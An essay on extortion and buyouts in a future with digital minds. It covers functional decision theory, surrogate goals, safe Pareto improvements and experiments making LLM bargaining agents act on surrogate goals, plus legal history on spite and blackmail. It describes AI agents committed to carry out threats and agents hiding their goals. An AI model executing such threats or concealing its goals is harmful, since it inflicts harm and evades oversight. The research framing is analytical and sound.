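Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a rational agent can refuse to pay even without a deposit. Their theory tells an agent to treat her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and to ask which output would have the best results. If other people can predict her, their predictions depend on the same procedure, so she should take them into account too. They compare it with two older theories: causal decision theory, which considers only what an act would cause, and evidential decision theory, which considers what the act would be evidence for.

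In one of their examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict perfectly whether the victim will pay, and runs the program only if the victim will. People who follow causal or evidential decision theory would pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million, so she blackmails them. She doesn't blackmail people who follow functional decision theory, because they would refuse.

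The example depends heavily on perfect prediction. Suppose the blackmailer is wrong about a fraction e of the people who would pay and the same fraction of those who would refuse. Someone who always refuses loses $1 million with probability e, and someone who always pays loses $1,000 with probability 1 − e, so refusing is the better policy only if e is below about 0.1 percent. For a demand of 20 backed by harm worth 100, e only has to be below 1 in 6. Opportunists therefore have a reason to threaten enormous harm and ask for little. But if the buyers act through AI systems whose code an opportunist can read, he may make very few mistakes.

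Evidential reasoning, which gave buyers a reason not to free-ride, can also make them easy to exploit. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, but once she has received the letter, paying is evidence that she doesn't. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, while causal and functional decision theorists refuse.

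The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. We could agree that people who refuse blackmail do better overall and still think that someone should pay once their blackmailer has started the program. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating Yudkowsky and Soares's theory as an account of which commitments to make, rather than a rival to older theories. Buyers who can still commit themselves don't need to settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that it is useful to be known for refusing.

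### When refusing does not help

A policy of refusing to pay will not stop a sincere seller like Cora, who would torment people even with no prospect of payment. If the buyers refused to pay any of the ten sadists in the earlier example, the full 1,000 of harm would occur.

Opportunists may not believe the policy, or may expect somebody else to pay, as kidnappers sometimes do when a government refuses to pay a ransom. They can also commit themselves before they find out what the buyers have decided. An opportunist might order his AI to do harm unless it receives 20, and tell it to ignore anything the buyers announce. The buyers can resolve in advance to refuse anyone who does this, but he can also decide in advance to ignore that resolution. Each side therefore wants to commit first, without waiting to learn what the other has done. If both commit, the AI carries out the threat.

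### Refusing threats but accepting sales

Buyers could try to refuse opportunists and still pay sincere sellers. Suppose an inspector correctly identifies nine in ten sincere sellers and nine in ten opportunists. If there are ten sincere sadists, the buyers pay nine of them 20 each and suffer harm worth 100 from the tenth. They lose 280 in total, instead of the 1,000 they would lose by paying none of them. Bluffing would be unprofitable for opportunists at those odds, but it would become profitable if the inspector were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

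The rule is harder to apply to owners who are partly sincere. The buyers should pay such an owner only for the harm the owner would have done anyway, but the owner may then carry out the rest of the threat.

If buyers can't tell the sellers apart, they can pay some of them at random. Paying 24 percent of sellers, just too few to make bluffing worthwhile, would save the buyers an average of 192 on the ten sadists compared with refusing everyone. Paying 16 percent, which would also deter opportunists who enjoy carrying out the threat, would save only 128. The buyers would also have to draw lots only once for each seller, even though they would want to pay the sadists who lost.

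Owners may also have a rule against giving in to threats. Under a law against torment, backed by force, an owner must stop or suffer the consequences. The buyers don't regard this as a threat, because they are protecting victims and not asking for payment. But an owner who believes they have a right to torment might see the law as extortion and refuse to comply. If both sides refuse all threats but disagree about what counts as one, they may end up fighting although neither set out to extort anything.

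### Dividing the gains without rewarding threats

Another approach is to agree on a pricing rule under which threats earn nothing. Some existing rules reward threats. One is the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, which starts from what would happen if each side tried to do as well as possible relative to the other, and then splits the gains from avoiding that fight equally. Suppose an opportunist would lose 10 by doing harm that would leave the buyers 100 worse off. Avoiding the harm saves the two sides 110, so each gets 55 more than in the fight, and the opportunist ends up with 45 even though he never wanted to do the harm.

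Alex Appel's ROSE value starts instead from what each side would do if it pursued only its own interests. In the simplest case, one side can only pay and the other chooses what to do. The payer offers just enough to make the best joint outcome as good for the other side as its own favourite outcome. If Cora values the torment at 20 units and the buyers value preventing it at 100, she gets 20 under ROSE and 60 under CoCo. The opportunist gets nothing under ROSE because he would rather not do the harm, and threatening something worse would not help him.

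Appel acknowledges that ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) still rewards some conditional threats. When both sides can act, the rule averages the results of letting each side go first. If the opportunist goes first, he can order his AI to do the harm unless the buyers pay him 20, and they will pay. If the buyers go first, he gets nothing, so on average he gets 10.

The rule also works only if both sides accept it. Cora has little reason to take 20 if she thinks she can get 60. And an opportunist can alter himself to enjoy torment, then charge for the enjoyment he would miss.

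### Giving opportunists something harmless to threaten

Buyers who can't prevent every threat may be able to change what people threaten to do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had this idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) gave the first published account. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and if the target refuses to pay, the extortionist can carry out the threat without killing anyone.

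People can't easily change what they care about, but they could give such a goal to an AI that negotiates for them. Suppose the buyers' AI agrees to 60 percent of demands for 20 units, and an opportunist carries out his threat whenever it refuses, at a cost to himself of 10:

| The opportunist threatens to... | Buyers lose if their AI pays | Buyers lose if it refuses | Buyers' average loss | Opportunist's average gain |
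|---|---|---|---|---|
| torment minds | 20 | 100 | 52 | 8 |
| make a platinum sphere | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The AI must really pay to prevent spheres, or the opportunist will go back to threatening torment. He also has no reason to prefer threatening spheres, since in the table he gains 8 either way. The buyers could give him one by making their AI slightly less willing to pay when he threatens torment. But if he doesn't know about the surrogate goal, or doesn't believe in it, the AI will refuse more threats of torment than before.

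Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive, which is difficult when buyers don't know how much the opportunist would lose by carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this problem with a threatener who alone knows his losses, such as damage to his reputation. Suppose an opportunist would lose 20 by tormenting minds, because other owners would retaliate, and 8 by making a sphere. With the AI in the table, he could expect to make 4 by threatening torment, which is less than the 5 he must spend to be convincing, so he would stay out. He could expect to make 8.80 by threatening a sphere, which is more than 5, so the surrogate goal has created a new opportunist. An opportunist who would lose much more by making a sphere might threaten torment instead. To get nearly every opportunist to choose the sphere,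 buyers have to keep the losses from making one low for nearly all of them, and that encourages more threats.

Having many buyers makes this harder. A threat of torment frightens everyone who cares about suffering, but a threat to make a sphere works only on people whose AIs object to spheres. If each buyer picks a different surrogate goal, an opportunist may do better by threatening torment and asking them all to pay. If they agree on one goal, each has a reason to secretly choose a rarer one that fewer people will threaten. An AI that has adopted a surrogate goal may also want to hide or drop it, because others can use it to extract money.

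Surrogate goals could make a policy of refusal safer. Baumann worries that opportunists might punish people for committing to refuse, to discourage others from doing so. If someone had first adopted a surrogate goal, such as preventing platinum spheres, the punishment might be to make those spheres rather than to cause real harm. Baumann also suggests that a surrogate goal could be to prevent something the agent would actually like, so that carrying out the threat would do good, but considers this version especially fragile.

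### Changing the game without changing who wins

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules of an interaction that leaves every party at least as well off, however the interaction is then played. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could avoid the destruction by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had by going to war.

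This can help people who can't agree on, or even guess, what will happen without a deal. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a friend who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play, when each game could reasonably go several ways. The friend can safely choose the second game if every outcome of the first corresponds to a better outcome of the second. This assumes that people will play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure once we remove any options that are always worse than another. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally.

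Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash. If we treat the game as a model of extortion, an opportunist dares by insisting on payment, buyers dare by refusing to pay, and the crash represents torment.

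In their version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0 whatever the first player does. The second player always does better by swerving, so nobody expects a concession. But the payoffs total 8 after a concession and at most 6 otherwise, so both players could gain by sharing the 8.

Before playing, they sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write will determine what they actually do:

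| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots between crashing and both swerving |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

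Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' choices matter less, but the better choice in any situation stays the same. In both versions, a player should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below 1 in 6. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as before. To make the payoffs −2 when both dare, the lottery must lead to a crash 5 times in 12. If the crash stands for torment, fewer than half of the standoffs that used to end in torment still do. Someone who wins by daring still gets 5, so a successful threat is worth as much as before.

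### When such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out which games allow such an improvement. They first remove options that no sensible player would choose, such as conceding, and look at the outcomes that remain. If the players can pay each other, an improvement exists whenever none of those outcomes has the highest total payoff in the original game. Otherwise, an improvement requires a player who gets the same payoff in every remaining outcome with the highest total. That payoff must be the player's best or worst among the remaining outcomes, and the player must get a different payoff in at least one of them.

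A simple ransom demand fails this test. If buyers pay 20, the money only moves from one side to the other, so their combined payoff is the same as when the opportunist gives up. Each side's own payoff differs between the two outcomes, so payments between the sides can't produce a safe improvement unless some other joint action would give them a higher combined payoff.

Different conditions apply when players can destroy some of their own resources but cannot pay each other. In a two-player game, an improvement exists if, for every remaining outcome, at least one player could do better without hurting the other. An improvement can also exist if this is true of all but one pair of payoffs, as long as that pair includes one player's best remaining payoff and that player could also get a different payoff.

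The third method brings in an outsider and works for almost any game in which the total payoff can vary. For the ransom demand, it would replace torment with payments to the outsider. If the buyers refuse and the opportunist insists, the buyers pay 100 and the opportunist pays 10, so both are as badly off as if he had carried out the threat. The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance. If the outsider thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of a standoff, the right is worth 11, which the two sides share equally.

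This protects the victims completely, but it also gives the opportunist 5.50 before he negotiates anything. He spent only 5 on looking dangerous, so people might make threats just to get a share of the outsider's money.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from 3 to 9 options per player, to see how often their methods work. Allowing players to destroy resources, and especially to pay each other, made improvements substantially more common and more valuable than they were under earlier methods. However, payments also tended to give players more to argue about when several improvements were possible. The results are weak evidence of how often extortion could be improved, because ransom demands don't resemble randomly generated games.

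### Would both sides sign?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether each side would choose to use such an arrangement. The players act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each owner prefers a different time, and neither likes a third time much, but both prefer it to not meeting. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting. Programs that can renegotiate would then switch to the third time, provided both specify the same improvement.

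DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players will always want a program that can renegotiate, even if they worry that it would look weak, as long as two conditions hold. First, they must be certain that nobody will punish them for it, meaning that any program that doesn't reach a new deal with theirs will respond just as it would have to their program's original plan. Second, they must prefer to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way. Under similar conditions, players are willing to renegotiate at least until they get the lowest payoff they could have in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse.

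For a fixed demand of 20, the worst efficient outcome for the buyers is to pay, and the worst for the opportunist is to get nothing. Renegotiation would therefore guarantee that the buyers lose no more than 20, which is far better for them than torment, and that he loses nothing, even if both held out to the end. But an opportunist who no longer risks losing 10 in a standoff may insist more often, or start making threats. The result assumes that he plans his moves as he would have without renegotiation.

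### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could act on a surrogate goal. They knew of no earlier experiments on the idea. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers aimed to make a model give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it would have given in to the ordinary threat.

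Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three separate prompts. In these prompts, the model checked for a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. If the model knew the threat was only to burn money, it might be less willing to give in.

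The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where someone could save money from burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models.

These results show that the method can work in simple cases, but the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were several generations old by 2026. At first, some models tended never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the models' instructions before they could test the method. The models could only give in or refuse, and no one played the extortionist, so the experiment can't show whether real extortionists would switch to threatening to burn money.

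### Opportunists who keep the money and sadists who want the harm

Baumann says that surrogate goals do not prevent people from losing resources to extortion or malicious agents from using those resources to gain power. If 200 opportunists approached the buyers' AI in the earlier table, they would collect about 2,400 units whether they threatened torment or platinum spheres. The opportunists could then spend those units on real torture chambers, much as JNIM reportedly spent a ransom on its war.

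Surrogate goals also don't work on Cora. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the threatener wants the harm only as a way to get paid, but Cora wants the torment itself and has no use for a platinum sphere.

A safe Pareto improvement could still include her if she would accept something else in place of the torment, because then she could be as well off without it. Like an ordinary buyout, it can't include owners who value only real suffering.

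An opportunist who has altered himself to enjoy cruelty is in between. Suppose he would now get pleasure worth 2 from carrying out a threat of torment, but would still lose 10 by making a sphere. If the buyers' AI agrees to 60 percent of demands involving spheres, he can expect to gain 8 from threatening to make one. To make threatening torment a worse choice for him, the AI would have to pay in response to fewer than a third of those threats. If he didn't believe the AI would refuse so often and threatened torment anyway, he would carry out more than two thirds of his threats, compared with 40 percent before the buyers tried to protect themselves.

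## Whether paying concedes a right to do harm

If you buy a car, you accept that the seller owned it. When buyers pay Cora not to torment anyone, they may likewise seem to accept that she was entitled to torment people. Many people would object to this even if the deal were cheap and attracted no opportunists.

Abolitionists debated whether paying slave owners conceded a right to own people. In 1833, the year Parliament voted to pay British slave owners, William Lloyd Garrison drafted a founding declaration for the American Anti-Slavery Society that opposed paying American ones. He argued that payment would surrender the principle that nobody can own another person, that slavery was a crime and therefore not something to sell, and that any compensation should go to the slaves.

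In 1846, English supporters of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, paid his legal owner about £150 to free him. Some abolitionists complained that the payment recognised a right to own him. Douglass replied that his friends had paid to release him from the owner's power, not to compensate the owner. William Lloyd Garrison also defended the purchase.

Garrison's two positions are consistent if people can pay someone without accepting that he has a just claim to the money. A family that pays a kidnapper admits only that he has their child. Buyers could take the same view of paying Cora, but this would be harder under a permanent public scheme. If the scheme's contracts were binding on both sides, Cora could sue over a late payment, and a judge would have to treat her restraint as something the buyers owed her for.

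### Who gains from the payment

Even if paying concedes no right to do harm, it may make a cruel owner much richer. If Bruno, who owns 10 units, accepted 90 more in return for a restriction, he would own 100, while an owner who had the same urges but had always resisted them would be paid nothing. In *Strategic Spillovers*, a study of people who cause harm in order to be paid to stop, the legal scholar Daniel Kelly cites an old legal maxim that wrongdoers should not profit from their own wrongs. Bruno's profit would violate that maxim even if nobody imitated him.

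Payment might also weaken a seller's conscience. Krauss discusses the economist Samuel Bowles, who argues that people who would have behaved well for moral reasons can lose sight of those reasons once someone pays them. Krauss replies that an omnivore who sees nothing wrong with eating meat has no moral motive to lose. The same reply applies to a sadist who thinks cruelty is permissible, but not to one who is cruel despite thinking it wrong. If the payments stopped, that sadist might feel less restraint than before they began.

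Buyers clearly risk becoming complicit in the cruelty if the owner spends the payment on torture chambers. But someone who pays Cora to stop completely, with goods she can't misuse, reduces the torment and contributes to none of it. Partial deals are harder to defend. Suppose buyers can afford to end the torment on only nine of Cora's ten units. If they promise to leave her alone on the tenth, they help protect that torment from anyone who might have stopped it. They would do better to pay for the nine without promising anything about the tenth.

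Garrison's complaint that the money goes to the wrong people is also hard to answer. Britain paid slave owners and required most of the people it freed to work without wages for several more years. When the US Congress freed the slaves in Washington, D.C., in 1862, it paid loyal owners up to $300 for each slave. It set aside up to $100 for each freed person, but only for those who agreed to leave the country.

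If Cora hasn't started tormenting anyone, there are no victims to compensate yet, and paying her may prevent there being any. If she has started, her victims will need somewhere to live and perhaps a great deal of care. Buyers who would count the torment as a loss of 100 could pay Cora 55, spend another 20 on her victims, and still be better off than if they had refused. Helping the victims doesn't make it fair to pay Cora, but it means the buyers' money doesn't benefit only her.

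### When paying is better than fighting

The main reply to these objections is that they matter less to a victim than being free. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln calculated that the government could free every slave in Delaware, at $400 each, for less than the cost of half a day of fighting. Freeing those in Washington and all four slave states that had stayed in the Union would cost as much as 87 days of fighting. That July, most of the congressmen from those states rejected his proposal. A buyout can't replace force if the owners won't sell, even when it costs less.

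When the owner will sell, the comparison depends on how well force would work. Suppose Cora would accept 55, and the buyers could besiege her star system instead. If the siege cost 60 and had an even chance of preventing the torment, the buyers would lose 110 on average, which is worse than doing nothing, so they should pay. If it cost 20 and had a 90% chance of working, they would lose only 30 on average, and paying 55 would be a mistake.

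A successful siege would also discourage imitators, while a payment may attract them. If paying Cora led to even one more demand for 55, the total cost would be 110, and the buyers would have done better to refuse. The reply is therefore strongest when the seller is sincere and well defended, and few others could copy her.

### Only legal rights can be sold

Krauss avoids the problem of conceding a right by letting people be paid to give up only what the law already allows them to do. In Krauss's market, a person can't pay a neighbour to stop using illegal drugs, because the neighbour has no legal ability to use them. Likewise, if torment is illegal, Cora can't be paid to give it up.

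This answers the objection, but it excludes many of the buyouts people would most want. If torment is illegal and the police can reach Cora, nobody needs to pay her. If it is illegal and nobody can reach her, she can torment people anyway, and Krauss's market offers no way to stop her. In a footnote, Krauss says paying people to obey the law may not be a bad idea, but doesn't endorse it and says the market can't handle such cases.

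Krauss's market would still apply where torment was legal, perhaps because the law didn't recognise digital minds as possible victims. Lawmakers there would already have conceded the right to torment, so a buyer would concede nothing further. But a market could make the law harder to change. Owners who hoped to sell their right to torment would have a reason to oppose a ban, and those who had paid for holdings that included this right could demand compensation if they lost it.

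A ban can help buyers even if it often fails. Suppose torment is worth 20 to Cora, and enforcers have a 1 in 4 chance of stopping her before she begins. Torment is then worth only 15 to her on average, so she should accept a lower price. Passing the ban before negotiating would also make clear that the buyers did not think she had a right to torment anyone.

### Laws against using property for extortion

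Krauss's market would tempt people to threaten legal but horrible acts. Someone who doesn't recycle, for instance, could threaten to rent every car at the local Hertz and leave the engines running until an environmentalist paid. Krauss calls this moral extortion and hopes courts could treat much of it as illegal, as they already treat blackmail. Krauss expects courts and legislatures would face more pressure to do so if the market grew.

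Kelly uses the broader term "strategic spillovers" for harm that people cause with their property so that others will pay them to stop. In nineteenth-century Chicago, speculators bought empty lots in residential areas and threatened to build livery stables, which were noisy and smelled of manure. The neighbours paid them not to build. Illinois courts would not decide whether a stable was a nuisance until it was operating, so the neighbours could not sue to prevent one.

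Some places have laws against a similar abuse, the spite fence, which a landowner builds to annoy a neighbour. In Massachusetts, a fence is a nuisance if it is unnecessarily more than six feet high and the owner put it up maliciously. In an 1889 case, quoted on H2O's casebook page for *Sundowner, Inc. v. King*, Judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that using property solely to injure others is "not one of the immediate rights of ownership."

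The House of Lords took a different view in 1895. A landowner named Pickles had begun to drain water that would otherwise have reached Bradford's supply, and the city complained that he was doing this only to make it buy him out. The Lords ruled that he could drain the water whatever his motive.

In *Spite and Extortion* (2013), the legal scholar Larissa Katz offers a principle that would count against Pickles. On this view, society gives owners the authority to decide which uses of their property are worthwhile. Owners abuse that authority when they decide something just to cause harm, whether they want the harm for its own sake or as a way to get something else. Cora and Dennis would both be abusing their rights, so a court would not have to determine which of them was sincere.

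Cora might reply that she does consider torment a worthwhile use of a galaxy, and that Katz leaves this judgement to the owner. *Abuse of Property Right Without Political Foundations*, a published response to Katz, raises another problem. It describes a man who is about to paint his white house yellow when a neighbour he hates says how attractive that would look. He paints it green instead, to deny his neighbour a pleasure and not because he thinks green a more worthwhile colour. Katz's theory seems to imply that he abused his rights, but few people would agree.

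The response accepts a rule against using property in order to harm others, but suggests that the rule could rest on the ordinary moral principle that we should not knowingly harm people. That basis suits buyouts better, since Cora would be acting wrongly because of what she does to her victims, whatever her opinion of how best to use a galaxy.

Existing law may give these proposals less support than Krauss hopes. According to the response to Katz, common-law courts usually ignore an owner's motives. Shoked (2016) argues in *Two Hundred Years of Spite* that scholars wrongly interpret even the law on spite as a test of malicious motive, and that such a test would be undesirable anyway.

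### A crime of threatening to destroy things

In *Saving Toby*, his article about the threatened rabbit, Stephen Sachs proposes a new crime called extortionate destruction. It would consist of threatening to destroy property in order to wrongfully obtain other people's property, if the destruction would not substantially benefit the owner. Most existing extortion laws don't cover threats to destroy one's own property, and Sachs worries that speculators could exploit this gap by buying a Picasso and threatening to burn it.

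Sachs distinguishes threats from offers by motive, using an example from the philosopher Grant Lamond. A man who plans to mow his lawn early on Sunday because he has errands in the afternoon can fairly ask his neighbours to pay him to wait, but not if he chose the early hour because they hate the noise. By this same test, Dennis is making a threat and Cora is not.

Cora benefits from the harm, so she might seem innocent of Sachs's crime. But in a footnote, Sachs cites Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman, who do not accept sadistic enjoyment as a legitimate reason for carrying out a threat. If courts agreed, Cora would be as guilty as Dennis. Most people would think she deserved that, but it would also be a crime for her to offer the buyers a deal that might spare her victims.

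The crime would have to be rewritten to cover torment, because someone who creates a mind in order to hurt it hasn't destroyed any property. Treating the mind as the owner's property would repeat the mistake that Garrison objected to. Sachs keeps the crime narrow because a general ban on threatening unwelcome things would also prohibit ordinary bargaining, such as a valued employee saying she will quit unless she gets a raise.

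Opportunists could also avoid making an explicit demand. Sachs notes that if Bob learns an embarrassing secret about Alice, he can legally accept money she offers for his silence, but he may be guilty of blackmail if he suggests the payment first. Under a similar rule for torment, Dennis could build his torture chambers where everyone could see them and wait for an offer.

Kelly considers making such deals impossible instead of punishing the people who propose them. If courts refused to enforce a contract with a Chicago speculator, he could take the neighbours' money and build the stable anyway. Knowing this, they would not pay, and he would have no reason to buy the lot. However, advanced AI might let Dennis and his buyers make binding deals without a court, in which case the law would have to forbid the payment itself.

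Kelly also describes Lee Anne Fennell's proposal to stop people from selling certain rights, which Brian Fitzpatrick applied to class-action lawsuits. Some people appeal a settlement only so that the lawyers will pay them to drop the appeal. If nobody could sell the right to appeal, these people wouldn't bother, but those with real objections would still be heard. The rule suits appeals because we want sincere objectors to continue. Applied to torment, it would discourage opportunists from making threats, but it would also have the terrible result of leaving sincere sadists free to carry on.

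### Would everyone accept such laws?

These remedies require a legal system with power over every owner, including those in well-defended star systems. Forethought says it is not obvious that a system that reliably prevented destructive threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

Owners might not sign such an agreement. Anyone who expected to profit from threats would lose by signing, and might demand payment first. If the others paid, they would be buying out every potential extortionist before any had made a threat. An owner who signed while weak might also withdraw after becoming strong. To prevent this, the others would need a force that could defeat any owner, and whoever commanded it could use it for extortion.

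Majority rule would remove the need for everyone's consent, but Forethought warns that a majority could then ban things that only a minority values. Kelly's analysis of livery stables shows how a ban can be better than doing nothing and still cost a great deal. In his example, three honest owners would each gain 17 from running a stable, at a cost of 10 to themselves and 5 to their neighbours. A fourth would gain only 8, at the same costs, and is interested only because the neighbours might pay him to stop:

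| Which stables operate | Total benefit minus total cost |
|---|---|
| All four | −1 |
| None, because of a ban | 0 |
| Only the three honest owners' | 6 |

Torment has no equivalent of the honest stable owners, so a ban on torment alone would eliminate nothing worth keeping. But lawmakers who couldn't tell which digital minds were suffering might ban digital minds altogether. Suppose a tenth of owners thought that creating happy digital minds was by far the best use of their resources, and the rest didn't care about such minds. The ban would deprive that tenth of nearly everything they valued, with almost no loss to the majority.

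A narrower law would protect that minority but let more torment go undetected. Forethought doesn't recommend a particular law, but it thinks we should try hard to prevent executed threats, even if that means considerable sacrifices.

### Terms for a limited scheme

If the law can't reach every cruel owner, buyers might still pay some of them on strict terms. Krauss, Kelly and Forethought do not design such a scheme, so most of the following terms are inferences from their arguments and from what went wrong with earlier payments.

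A cut-off date would limit how many people could sell. Buyers would consider only owners who were already cruel on a date before anybody discussed the scheme, and only the holdings they had then. An opportunist who built torture chambers later would get nothing. The date has to be a surprise, because owners who expected it could expand their holdings first. Some factories, for example, increased production of waste gas in the years that later determined how many credits they could earn.

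The buyers would also have to hold to the cutoff date when new sadists appeared. Suppose two come forward after the date, each ready to do harm worth 100 but willing to stop for 20. Paying them would save the buyers 160. If more than eight opportunists then demanded 20 each because the buyers had shown that the date was flexible, the exception would have been a mistake. But if the buyers refuse, both sadists' victims suffer only because the sadists came forward after the date.

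A single joint buyer could keep to the date more easily than a crowd, and would consider the threats that each payment might encourage. Kelly describes how wealthy San Franciscans in the 1850s jointly offered to buy the land where a brewer planned to build, sending a neighbour, the lawyer and politician Milton Latham, to make the offer. The brewer seems to have been a sincere seller, but a speculator in the same city bought a lot for a brothel because he knew the neighbours would buy him out.

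A joint buyer would have to stop its members from paying on their own, since the member who cared most about preventing torment would be tempted to save victims the group had refused to pay for. It would also attract opportunists, who could gain access to everyone's money by frightening or bribing its managers.

To avoid rewarding cruelty, the buyer could pay only what a holding was worth for peaceful purposes. British officials instead based compensation on the market prices of slaves, which reflected the work that owners could force them to do. Under a peaceful-use price, the government would have paid plantation owners for their land, if it had wanted the land, but nothing for the people they enslaved.

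This price would discourage Dennis, because he would get no more for his galaxies than he could have got without threatening anyone, and he would lose what he had spent on torture chambers. Agnes might accept it if it were enough to buy an estate near the Sun. But Bruno values harmless uses a tenth as much as cruelty, so he would give up ten units worth 10 to him and get goods worth only 1. He and many other sincere sadists would refuse.

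Governments that need land for a road can force the owner to sell, often at the market price. Enforcers could take Bruno's holding on the same terms if they could reach it, and he might resist less if he knew he'd be paid. If they couldn't reach it, the buyer would have to offer more or leave Bruno's victims to suffer.

Sachs considers a more generous limit, much like Nozick's, that would make it a crime to demand much more than the owner would gain from the destruction. If torment were worth 20 to Cora, a similar limit would let her charge about 20, so she would still be paid for being cruel. Sachs also warns that prosecutors might mistake sellers for extortionists when they only had unrealistic hopes.

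The buyer could pay in goods that are hard to use for harm, such as a temple or a beautiful landscape. Krauss's reason for suggesting payment in kind is that people find some trades less repugnant when no money changes hands. For example, buying a kidney is illegal, but kidney exchanges let two patients swap donors when their own relatives are medically incompatible with them. The public might likewise accept giving a fanatic a temple more readily than giving him a cheque.

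However, paying an owner in harmless goods can free up their other resources for harm. Suppose an owner has 10 units and spends 2 of them on comforts and 8 on torment. If the buyer provides the comforts, the owner can spend all 10 on torment. Payment in kind is therefore safe only if the owner would not otherwise have bought the goods, or if the deal also restricts how the owner uses their other resources.

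That restriction would have to last as long as the holding and apply to any later owner. Otherwise, Cora could sell her galaxies to Bruno, who would not be bound by it. Kelly points out that a stable owner whom the neighbours had already paid could hire an agent to threaten them again, so the restriction should also cover anyone acting for the owner.

Enforcement would be the main weakness. Krauss notes that a phone's location can show whether someone has gone to church as promised, but torment on a hidden computer would be much harder to detect. The buyer could hold some of the owner's property as a deposit and keep it if inspectors found any torment. If hidden torment were worth 1 unit to the owner and inspectors had a 1 in 5 chance of finding it, the deposit would have to be worth more than 5 units to the owner. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, the deposit would have to be worth more than 1,000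 units, which might be more than the owner had.

The restriction also need not describe torment as the owner's right. If torment is illegal but nobody can reach Cora to enforce the ban, the buyer could pay her to dismantle her defences and let inspectors in. The ban would remain in force, and she might be legally entitled to her weapons and privacy, so they could be hers to sell even on Krauss's terms. But once she disarmed, the others could seize everything she owned, so she would want strong guarantees against this. She would probably also demand immunity for any torment she had already committed, and her victims might resent that more than the money.
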